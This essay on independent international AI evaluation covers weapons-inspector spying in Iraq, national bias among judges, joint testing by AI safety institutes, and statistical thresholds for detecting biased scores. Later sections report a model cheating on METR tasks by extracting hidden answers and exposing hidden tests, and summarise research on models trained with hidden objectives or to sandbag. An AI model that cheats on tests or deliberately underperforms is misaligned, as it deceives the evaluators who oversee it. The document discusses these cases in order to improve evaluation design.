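Even when graders know whose work they are judging, colleagues from other countries can limit their bias. Weapons inspectorates, international courts and sports federations have relied on this safeguard for decades. In the 1990s the United Nations sent inspectors of many nationalities to search Iraq for banned weapons, but most were still paid by their own governments, and the mission ended in a spying scandal.

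### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid, according to the plan for its successor published by the United Nations (2000). This was practical, since most people who know how to build such weapons presumably work for governments, but it meant that the experts had careers to return to at home.

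Some governments also lent spying equipment. UNSCOM wanted to listen to the Iraqi security units that were hiding weapons material. According to Time, Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply scanners that could pick up the units' radios and mobile phones. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks, and British experts helped decipher the recordings. The Los Angeles Times (2002) described operatives who planted cameras and microphones in a hotel room in Romania, where an Iraqi scientist was trying to buy banned missile parts. This could help the inspectors, but it also involved several intelligence services in the mission.

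The Arms Control Association noted that UNSCOM had already faced accusations of American interference in 1998. On 6 January 1999, Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he considered convincing evidence that the inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi regime. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials admitted that day to receiving intelligence from the inspectors, but called it a by-product of the search for weapons. They denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

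In a second report, published on 2 March, Gellman (1999) wrote that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed and operated, to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The operation was designed to gather information unrelated to banned weapons. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known.

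Much of this rests on unnamed sources, and the details conflict. A 1999 article on the Federation of American Scientists website pointed out that one newspaper reported a single CIA spy in Baghdad, while a magazine reported several military intelligence agents. The article claims that France and Russia also used inspectors as spies.

These reports accuse governments of abusing the inspectors' access, not of biasing the results, and none shows that UNSCOM's findings about Iraqi weapons were wrong. Mixed nationality offers little protection against such abuse. A French inspector could object to an American colleague's draft report, but would have had no reason to open up the American's equipment. The disclosures still did lasting harm because they gave Iraq a good reason to distrust inspectors. Hans Blix, who led the next inspectorate, argued that they had badly hurt the UN's credibility.

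Blix's organisation, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. Its organisational plan changed the staff's employer and separated several jobs:

- The UN hired and paid most of the staff. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN employees to seek or receive instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them.
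- Governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.
- Additional specialists came from a roster of people whom UNMOVIC had trained, and they worked under UN contracts.
- Governments could pass intelligence only to Blix or to one designated office. The flow had to be "one-way only", although UNMOVIC could ask for clarification and indicate what interested it.
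- The operations division chose the members of each team and proposed its chief inspector to Blix. The head of a separate analysis division led the drafting of the quarterly report, which Blix took to a panel of commissioners before it went to the Security Council.

Former UNSCOM staff could apply for the new posts but had no right to them. By late 2000, UNMOVIC had a core staff of 43 from 20 countries, according to a quarterly report from the United Nations (2000).

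Voice of America's Ardery (2000), in *U-N Iraq Arms Inspections*, reported that the new employment rules were meant to answer Iraq's complaint about spies. They did not persuade Iraq to cooperate. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* reported that four days after the Security Council approved the plan, Iraq's deputy prime minister said inspectors would not return. Inspectors returned only in November 2002, under the threat of war. Blix then told Reuters that he could not rule out spies on his own team and would order off any he found, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy. A UN contract changes who pays an inspector and who can dismiss one, but not the inspector's citizenship or where he or she will look for the next job.

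### Who may inspect whom

The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after a war, but states that accept inspections by treaty usually get some say over who carries them out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW sends its members a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities. A state accepts any inspector it doesn't refuse in writing within 30 days. It can also object later, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it can't remove an accepted inspector from that team. A state that demands a challenge inspection may ask to send an observer, whom the accused state can turn away. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team.

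The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement gives states more power over who inspects them. The agency needs a state's consent to each inspector, and the state may withdraw it at any time. If repeated refusals hamper inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, but the refusals remain in effect in the meantime.

Iran used this power in September 2023, days after the United States, Britain, France and Germany criticised it at a Board meeting. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. He acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed this, but called it disproportionate and unprecedented. The IAEA could send other inspectors, but they would need years to learn as much about Iran's enrichment plants.

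A veto over individual inspectors therefore tends to exclude those who know a state's plants best, because a state with something to hide has most to fear from them. But abolishing the veto would be a mistake, because a government that remembers UNSCOM has a legitimate interest in keeping out spies. The OPCW's ban on late removals is a sensible compromise. An agency could also allow each state a fixed number of refusals a year, enough to exclude a few suspected spies but not a third of the experts.

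### Judges who favour their own country

UNMOVIC's rules deal with people who take orders from home, but people may also favour their own country without being told to. Researchers can measure this kind of bias because courts and sports federations have recorded judges' votes and marks for decades.

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has 15 judges, no two from the same country. A state without a judge of its own nationality on the bench may appoint one for its case. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own.

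Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, estimated each judge's position from the court's divided votes up to January 2023, using the same family of statistical methods that CAISI used to rank AI models. The judges differed along much the same lines as their home states do in the UN General Assembly. This does not prove that governments instruct the judges, who may share the legal training and political outlook of their compatriots. Whatever the cause, if allies tend to vote together, a panel of ten nationalities can contain far fewer than ten independent opinions.

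In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz studied figure skating and ski jumping. Skating judges rated their compatriots higher than the other judges did, by 0.45 of the usual standard deviation of marks for a single performance. The other judges also gave a skater higher marks when one of the skater's compatriots was on the panel.

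That second effect was larger in total, although the compatriot's own mark rose about three times as much as each colleague's. On an eight-judge panel, the compatriot would add three units of extra score and the seven colleagues would add seven between them. In Zitzewitz's data, the colleagues accounted for 70 to 75% of the advantage. Judges were more likely trading votes than showing a shared taste in skating, which can't easily explain why a judge marks a foreign skater more generously on days when a compatriot of the skater is on the panel.

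Ski jumping judges also favoured their compatriots, but Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, reports that the other four judges lowered their marks very slightly, which left the jumper no better off. A later study of 15,000 jumps by Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, whose abstract appears in *Ski Jumping Judging Bias* (2022), confirmed the favouritism but found no significant reaction from the other judges, so this correction may not be dependable. The size of the bias also varied a lot by country. According to Science Norway, Russian judges gave their compatriots 0.22 style points more than the other judges did, which is large compared with the typical spread of 0.3 points for one jump.

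Zitzewitz attributes the contrast between the sports largely to who appoints the judges. The international ski federation selects them for events such as the Olympics, and it favoured those who had shown the least bias. In figure skating, the national federations selected the most biased judges. Judges seem to have responded to these incentives. Ski jumping judges were less nationalistic at minor contests than at major ones, apparently to protect their chances of an Olympic invitation, while skating judges were more nationalistic at minor contests. Two sports are a small sample, and they differ in other ways, but the finding is a strong hint that governments should not choose an agency's testers.

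These studies can't show which judge is right. Zitzewitz (2012) points out in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* that a compatriot judge may be correcting an unfair bias among the other judges. The comparison of Norland's and Sudland's scores for Larch and Rowan had the same limit.

### Dropping the extreme marks

Many sports drop the highest and lowest marks and average the rest. Suppose four graders give an answer 3, 4, 5 and 5 out of 10. A fifth thinks it deserves a 4 but gives it a 10 because a compatriot's model wrote it. In a plain average, the dishonest mark raises the result from 4.2 to 5.4. With the highest and lowest marks dropped, it raises the result only from 4.33 to 4.67. The result still rises because both 5s now count, but a 10 raises it no more than a 5 would.

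Dropping the highest and lowest marks may also change how judges behave. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 marks in halfpipe skiing, where judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges marked each run and every mark counted. The ski federation then used six or seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest marks. Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than their colleagues did. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, 66% lower and no longer statistically significant.

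That result is promising but not conclusive. The fall is not statistically significant across the whole sample, although it is in men's finals. Krumer and colleagues calculate that the additional judge could account for a reduction of at most 20%. They also mention that some of the fall might be explained by an automatic alert, which has warned the head judge of outlying marks since the 2019/20 season.

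Dropping the highest and lowest scores protects against one biased judge but not against a bloc. Until 2002, figure skating went further and let the median judge decide each skater's rank, so five of the nine judges could decide the winner on their own. Zitzewitz argued in 2006 that skating and ski jumping both discarded too much information, and that skating's rule may have made vote trading easier. An agency's panel would have the same weakness if several of its members came from closely allied countries.

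### Hiding the judge is not blinding

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, the French judge Marie-Reine Le Gougne indicated that her national federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing. She later withdrew the statement. From the next season, the International Skating Union stopped publishing which judge had given which mark. It argued that judges could safely break a corrupt promise if nobody could see their votes, much like the case for a secret ballot.

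Once marks were anonymous, Zitzewitz could no longer compare the compatriot's mark with the others, so he compared each skater's scores with and without a compatriot on the panel, allowing for how strictly each round was marked. The advantage of having a compatriot was about 20% larger in 23 events with anonymous marks than in 16 events before the scandal. A compatriot had no detectable effect on the parts of the later scoring system that depended on a formula or on obvious faults such as falls, so skaters with a compatriot on the panel were probably not just performing better.

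The 20% increase was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that anonymity made things worse, though it does count against the claim that anonymity helped. The average panel had grown from 8.4 judges to 11.1 over the same period, which should have diluted a single compatriot's influence. Zitzewitz's later checks, under a new scoring system, suggested that vote trading had continued, because skaters still got slightly higher marks when a compatriot was judging another discipline at the same event.

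Identity blinding withholds the information a judge needs to favour a compatriot. Under the skating reform, judges could still see who was on the ice, but outsiders lost the information they needed to detect favouritism. The union promised to monitor its judges internally, but its interest in appearing fair made it a poor substitute for outside researchers.

An AI agency might have good reasons to withhold its graders' names, such as protecting them from pressure at home. It could still give each grader a permanent code, state the grader's nationality and publish every mark in a form that is easy to analyse, as Zitzewitz recommends for skating. On a team with one member per country, however, a grader's nationality would identify them to anyone who knew the team. The agency would then have to choose between protecting its graders and letting outsiders check their marks, and the skating results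 support letting outsiders check.

Zitzewitz calculates that published marks from 20 to 25 performances are enough to detect a bias as large as the one in figure skating. With 20 marks, the standard error is about 0.22 standard deviations, half the size of that bias. In halfpipe skiing, the bias before the reform was only about 0.17 standard deviations, so it would take about 140 marks to bring the standard error down to half the bias. An AI grader or a human expert can mark that many answers in one evaluation.

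### Mixed teams for AI tests

AISI and CAISI worked together on the Kimi K3 evaluation, and the members of the International Network have run joint exercises. These arrangements involve more than one nationality, but the testers work for national institutes. A team modelled on UNMOVIC would work for an international body, under a leader whom that body appointed, and would produce a single report.

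Secrecy would be an obstacle. Tests for dangerous abilities can involve unpatched software flaws or details of biological weapons, and a host government may admit only people with its own security clearance. Governments share such secrets most readily with close allies, so a team that looks international might come from a single bloc. The agency could reduce this problem by dividing the work. Members without clearance could still check the model version, the computing budget and the scoring rules, which can introduce a good deal of bias and can be checked without access to dangerous secrets.

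Export rules could have a similar effect. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. If a government applied such a rule to model weights or hacking tools, a foreign team member might need a licence to do the job. An official who dislikes a tester could then veto them without announcing it, by leaving the application unanswered, whereas Iran had to notify the IAEA of its refusals. An agency could reverse the OPCW's rule on silence by treating an unanswered application as refused after 30 days, and could publish the number of refusals by country.

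The national institutes already employ many of the experts, so the agency may also want to borrow their staff. UNSCOM's history supports putting these experts on the agency's own payroll and forbidding them to take instructions from home. The agency could accept advice on methods from a tester's former institute while banning reports back to it. That ban would be hard to enforce, because a tester who returns home after two years will remember the hidden questions. Temporarily barring testers from returning to the same institute would help, but it would also discourage good applicants.

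The choice of team leader matters at least as much as the mix of members. A leader who controls the schedule could divide the effort unequally between models, even if every member was fair. The agency should appoint the leader, as UNMOVIC's chairman did, and should probably exclude nationals of the developer's country and of that country's main rival. Eligible leaders might be hard to find, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and most experienced testers come from a few countries. If so, the agency could appoint two leaders from rival states and require both to approve the elicitation plan before the test starts.

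UNMOVIC's practice of having different people carry out inspections and draft the reports is worth copying, because it stops a team leader from quietly rewriting an unwelcome finding. But the drafters may not have seen the test, so the team should confirm the facts before publication, and any member should be able to publish a dissent. The International Court of Justice publishes its judges' dissenting opinions, and researchers could study bias on the court only because its votes are public. Members may dissent whenever their own country's model does badly, so an agency could require every dissent to name the disputed step and state how correcting it would change the score. Colleagues could then rerun that part of the test.

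The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum of September 2026 contains useful rules on independence, though it concerns evaluators who work inside companies. Under its rules, frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payments that depend on their findings. The evaluators should have full editorial control and be free to publish disagreements, including those with the company's own employees. Redactions before publication should be limited in time and made only to protect interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets. The rules also include protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.

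These rules would not have stopped what happened in Iraq, since an evaluator could meet all of them while working closely with an intelligence service. The letter also asks companies to give evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, except to customer and other third-party data. That access would make the tests much better, but it is also the kind that a foreign government would most like to exploit. For a multinational team, the letter's conditions would need an equivalent of Article 100 and public disclosure of any government that pays an evaluator or has lent one to the team.

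## Testing the same AI model in several countries

When institutes test the same model separately, an agency can learn from the differences between their results, whereas a mixed team settles its differences before publishing a single result. Members of the International Network have held three joint exercises since 2024. They found that honest testers can easily get scores 5 or 10 points apart, a gap as large as many of the biases an agency would want to detect.

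### The pilot of November 2024

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Their experts met every week and ran the tests with two software toolkits, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore (unrelated to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi). The exercise is now mostly of historical interest because the model and tests are out of date, but it still shows clearly what happens when several institutes give one model the same test.

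The main benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. SQuAD 2.0 uses the F1 score, which rewards answers that contain the right words and few others. Strong models probably already scored near the top on both benchmarks, but the institutes wanted to study the process of joint testing more than the model.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
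|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The institutes exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they set on the length of its reasoning. After they corrected these differences, the gap almost disappeared.

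On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the wording mattered. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and got a score 9.4 points higher than the British team's.

The American institute gave the American model its highest score on both tests, which might suggest national bias to someone who saw only the scores. The prompts are enough to explain the SQuAD gap. But because the institutes tested only one model, the exercise couldn't have distinguished skilful elicitation from favouritism. If the American team had put the same effort into a French model and also scored it 9 points above the British result, that would have shown the team was good at elicitation in general. It would have been a reason for concern if the team had produced a higher score only for Llama.

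### Ten languages in February 2025

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested whether models behave differently in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. The members translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks into ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, producing 6,000 new prompts.

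Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. An AI grader marked the answers, and experts from each member institute checked the marks in the languages they knew. The AI grader's results looked fairly similar across languages, but the experts found errors in several of them, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Even with detailed instructions, experts checking the same language disagreed about how to judge some answers, and they asked for more precise marking rules.

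Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests to find out whether the computing environment affected the results. This was the closest the exercise came to duplicate testing.

The members also tested Mistral Large's hacking skills, using the public benchmark Cybench and a private one from France. Britain ran both, with ten attempts at each task. The members were mainly interested in whether working in Japanese or Korean changed the model's performance. In a study of national bias, a French benchmark would be a poor choice for a French model, because the benchmark's developers might know what the model does well. The members agreed on the prompts for the hacking tests beforehand, which avoided much of the checking that had followed the pilot.

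### Agents in July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States is not listed, although the participants used CAISI's version of Cybench.

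Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and ran the tests with Moonshot. Each model received 156 tasks in English and in eight other languages. One task asked the agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a social security number. The agent passed such a task only if it refused outright. Each member then graded the agents' behaviour in one to three languages.

Model A, a large closed-weight model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged 23%. Two other models also graded the agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that these AI graders disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of the tasks, and were more lenient in most languages. The organisers kept the AI grades off the humans' main marking sheet, a simple form of blinding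 between graders that members had asked for in the previous round.

Britain led the work on hacking. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on the 40 tasks in Cybench and the 79 easier tasks in Intercode. They started from common settings and then varied one thing at a time. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode tasks but only about 10% of the Cybench tasks. Neither the testers' changes to the instructions nor the removal of a single tool had a significant effect, and doubling the computing budget hardly helped.

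Some attempts failed because of faults in the tests rather than the models' lack of ability. In one Intercode task, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search suggested technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. More capable models could probably have worked around these faults, but a faulty test may still lower one model's score more than another's, even if nobody intended it.

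The participants called the models A to F in their report, which hid the names from the public but not necessarily from the graders. The French team wrote that developers advertise both A and B as fluent in French, so it evidently knew something about them. Code names also make mistakes harder to notice. For example, according to the detailed results, Model E gets worse as the testers increase the randomness of its answers, but according to the conclusions and the British summary, Model F does.

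Two teams can calculate different scores from the same set of answers. The Canadian team gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, or 89 of 156 tasks, while the French team gives 60%. The report doesn't explain the difference, but it could easily have arisen if the French team left out eight tasks that the graders had marked as impossible to assess, since 89 passes out of the remaining 148 is 60%.

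### Why these exercises could not reveal national bias

The Network designed the three exercises to compare methods, not to detect national bias, and in 2025 it explicitly gave less weight to what the tests showed about the models. The results can't reveal whether there was such bias either. In the fraud tests, each country mostly graded its own language, so a low pass rate in Korean could mean the model behaves worse in Korean or the Korean graders are strict. Because the models are anonymous, outsiders can't check whether graders favoured a developer from their own country. The models that the Network did name, in the first two exercises, were all American or French, and China is not a member.

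The three institutes in the pilot corrected their work together until they understood why their scores differed. This made the scores more accurate but less independent. If one institute had been biased, the others might have persuaded it to correct the bias, or it might have shifted their scores towards its own.

An exercise meant to detect national bias would need at least two institutes and two models from rival countries. Each institute would independently test both models and send its scores to the agency in a sealed file. The institutes would compare logs and correct mistakes only after submitting their scores. The agency would then publish the scores from before and after the corrections, as the Network did with Singapore's GSM8K result.

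### The guide of 2026 and the nearest cases since

The Network included several of these lessons in its July 2026 best-practice guide. It advises evaluators to use a common toolkit, keep complete logs and record the model's version, provider and settings, so that others can repeat the test. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve the experiments, and even a draft report, before they receive the model. But the guide has no procedure for a second institute to repeat a test, and no rule on what to do if two institutes disagree.

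NAAIMES suggests that evaluators compare a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy, to avoid testing a damaged copy. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it could also hide bias, because every institute that follows it will adjust its set-up towards the developer's scores. Testers may also look harder for faults when a model from home does badly than when a rival's does. The final scores would then favour the home model even if every correction was genuine. An institute can avoid this by spending the same time on checks for every model and logging the checks that found nothing.

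AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated the frontier model Kimi K3 in 2026, so there are no separate scores to compare. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the American models averaged 76.2% against Kimi K3's 32.2%, and that the two institutes did not name those models. A third institute could repeat the tests on Kimi K3, because its weights are due to be public, but it couldn't repeat the whole comparison.

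UK AISI and CAISI came closer to duplicate testing without a joint plan. AISI tested the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both of which CAISI had also evaluated, and announced that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way once Moonshot had released the weights. AISI used its own tasks and simulated networks, so agreement between the two institutes about how far these models lag is more informative than a joint score. But because the tasks differ, nobody can trace a disagreement to a particular step. Both institutes also belong to governments that are wary of China.

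### One model, three honest results

Institutes can get very different results from the same model even if they agree on everything it did. In June 2026, METR (2026), an American research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

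GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer, and elsewhere it slipped code into its submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same software. Its estimate depended on how it treated these attempts:

- Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40.
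- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, but each rule is defensible. An employer wants to know whether a model can do the work properly, so cheating should count as failure. Someone worried about misuse might care more about what the model achieved than how it did so. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

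The same problem affects a simple pass rate. Suppose a model solves 80 of 200 tasks fairly, cheats on 30 and fails 90. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 55% if it counts as success, and 47% if the testers leave those tasks out. Two institutes could therefore publish scores 15 points apart even if neither was biased. Norland's institute would show national bias if it counted Larch's cheating as success and Rowan's as failure.

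METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats, so agreeing on a rule beforehand solves only part of the problem. Cheating also occurs in other institutes' evaluations and with other models. In July, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Institutes should therefore publish their scores under each reasonable rule, as METR did, along with the number of attempts they classed as cheating.

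### How large a gap has to be

Even with identical rules, two scores will differ by chance. Suppose the Norland and Sudland institutes each give Larch 200 tasks, drawn separately at random from a large pool, and Larch can solve 40% of the pool. The standard error of each score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Since the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between the scores is √2 times as large, or 4.9 points. Chance will produce a gap of more than 1.96 × 4.9, or about 9.6 points, only one time in 20, which is the usual threshold for calling chance an unlikely explanation. A gap of at least 8 points would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it would be weak grounds for accusing a government's institute of bias.

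A smaller gap doesn't clear the institute either. If there is a true difference of 5 points between the two institutes, a test with 200 tasks each has less than one chance in five of detecting it. Statisticians usually want at least an 80% chance, which they call 80% power. The number of tasks that each institute needs for this is

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / gap²

where p is the pass rate, 1.96 sets the 95% threshold and 0.84 sets the power. With p = 0.4 and a gap of 0.05, n is about 1,500.

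The institutes need far fewer tasks if they use the same ones. With separate sets, one institute may happen to choose harder tasks, which can widen the gap between their scores. If both use the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores and has no effect on the gap. Only tasks that one institute records as a success and the other as a failure affect it. If these make up a share D of n tasks, the standard error of the gap is about √(D/n). For separate sets, the equivalent of D is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48, by the same formula that gave the rate of chance disagreement between the NeurIPS committees. For two institutes that run the same tasks with similar settings, D might be 0.1 or 0.2.

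Testing for national bias in particular requires more data, because the agency has to compare the gap on Larch with the gap on Rowan, and that comparison involves the random errors of four scores instead of two.

| Design, with a 40% pass rate | Smallest gap that chance is unlikely to explain, with 200 tasks | Tasks needed to detect a true 5-point gap with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Two institutes, one model, separate tasks | 9.6 points | 1,500 for each institute |
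| Two institutes, one model, same tasks, different results on 20% | 6.2 points | 630 |
| Two institutes, one model, same tasks, different results on 10% | 4.4 points | 310 |
| Two institutes, two models, separate tasks for each test | 13.6 points | 3,000 for each of the four tests |

Most tests of agents are much smaller than this. Cybench has 40 tasks, and The Decoder reports that the joint evaluation of Kimi K3 included 41 exploit-writing tasks. With about 40 separate tasks each, two institutes' scores would have to differ by more than 21 points. Following the Network's guide would raise the threshold, because it suggests reserving only 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final score and using most of the rest to tune prompts. Reserving 50 tasks out of 200, for example, raises the threshold from 9.6 points to about 19. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and an institute with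 few tasks would do better to tune its prompts on a different benchmark.

In the 2025 hacking tests, repeating the tasks reduced the uncertainty in the success rate over the first five attempts, but further attempts made little difference. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks give a good estimate of how a model does on those tasks, but 400 different tasks would give much more information about how it would do on others.

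Sharing tasks reveals each government's hidden questions to another government and conceals any bias in the choice of tasks. If both institutes use the same 300 tasks about Norland tax forms, they may agree that Larch is the better model even if those tasks favor it. An agency could have each institute run a common set of tasks and a set of its own, and report the two scores separately. If Norland's and Sudland's results agree on the common set but differ on their own sets, the choice of tasks is the likely cause.

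The agency could also save money by testing in two rounds. AISI summarises advice from France's institute to start with light testing and go deeper only if there are signs worth pursuing. Two institutes could begin with 200 common tasks and run a larger second round if the gap between their results looked suspicious. They would need new tasks for the second round and should analyse its results separately. Otherwise, the chance extremes that triggered the second round would distort its result.

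### Allies with the same toolkit

An agency might hope that averaging the scores of several institutes would cancel out their biases. This works well only if the biases are independent. Suppose that institutes' biases towards a particular model have a standard deviation σ (sigma) of 6 points, and that any two institutes' biases have a correlation ρ (rho). A correlation of 0 means that one institute's bias reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they are always the same. The average of k institutes then has an error with the variance

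σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The typical error is the square root of this. For four institutes with independent biases, it is 6/√4, or 3 points. If ρ is 0.5, it is √(36 × 0.625), or 4.7 points. Adding more institutes then hardly helps, because the shared part of the bias never averages out. Even with hundreds of institutes, the error would stay above 4.2 points, the same as for two independent institutes. An agency should therefore prefer one institute from a rival state to several more from the same alliance.

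Nobody has measured ρ for national institutes, but several things could raise it. Allied governments tend to distrust the same developers. Their institutes also share tools. In the 2025 hacking tests, the British, European and Australian testers used the same benchmarks and common baseline settings. A wrong file name in a shared task would make a model fail unfairly in all three countries' tests. Relying on the developer can have a similar effect. When METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. A second evaluator that used the same scores would add little independent evidence.

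Agreement between such institutes can be misleading. If ρ were 0.9, the scores of four institutes would typically differ from their average by only about 2 points and would seem to confirm one another, but the average would have a typical error of 5.8 points.

A shared toolkit may still be worthwhile. It prevents accidents such as Singapore's 6.3-point error, so it may reduce σ while it raises ρ. If it cut σ from 6 points to 4 and raised ρ from 0 to 0.5, the average of four institutes would have an error of 3.2 points, only slightly more than the original 3. The main drawback is that institutes with the same toolkit can't discover its faults by comparing scores. An agency could let most institutes use a shared toolkit such as Inspect and pay at least one to write its own software from the published description of the test.

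### Control models and blind audits

Duplicate testing can show that two institutes disagree, but not which one is wrong. The OPCW can find out by using control samples, because it knows what they contain. An AI agency could similarly use control models with known abilities or planted flaws. It would send these to the institutes unmarked, mixed in with the models being evaluated.

Researchers have already tried planting flaws in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit quirks of the systems that score answers during training. One supposed quirk was that these systems gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate without being asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them found it. The fourth did not, and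 it was the only team that could only question the model, without access to its weights or training data.

For an international agency, that difference in access matters as much as the success rate. An institute in the developer's country may have the model's weights while foreign institutes test over the internet. If the home institute finds a planted flaw and the others miss it, the agency will have learned about their access rather than their honesty or skill. It should give every institute the same access to control models, or compare only institutes with equal access.

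Hidden abilities may be harder to find than hidden objectives. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, including AISI researchers, describes a contest to detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods that relied only on questions and answers failed against a model that convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of the sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved the models that were not sandbagging.

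If skilled testers miss such models, one low score for a control model is poor evidence that an institute is biased. But sandbagging models would still help the agency compare elicitation. The agency knows what the model can do without sandbagging, so it can measure how much of that ability each institute brings out, and whether the institute works equally hard on models from different countries.

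More control models are becoming available. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Any institute could download these models and learn to recognise them, so an agency could not use them, but the agency could make new ones with the same methods.

Most of these models are used to test whether institutes can find a flaw. To check ordinary scores, the agency needs a model whose pass rate it knows. It can't just measure that rate, because its own testers may also fail to bring out the model's full ability. The agency could partly solve this by training an able model to sandbag, failing a chosen 120 of 200 tasks whatever the prompt. If the model solved all the others, its true score would be 40%. In practice it would sometimes fail an easy task or solve one it was trained to fail, so the agency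 would have to run it many times with different prompts to see how stable the score was.

### Grading the institutes

Laboratories commonly express the result of a proficiency test as a z-score:

z = (reported score − known score) / allowed spread

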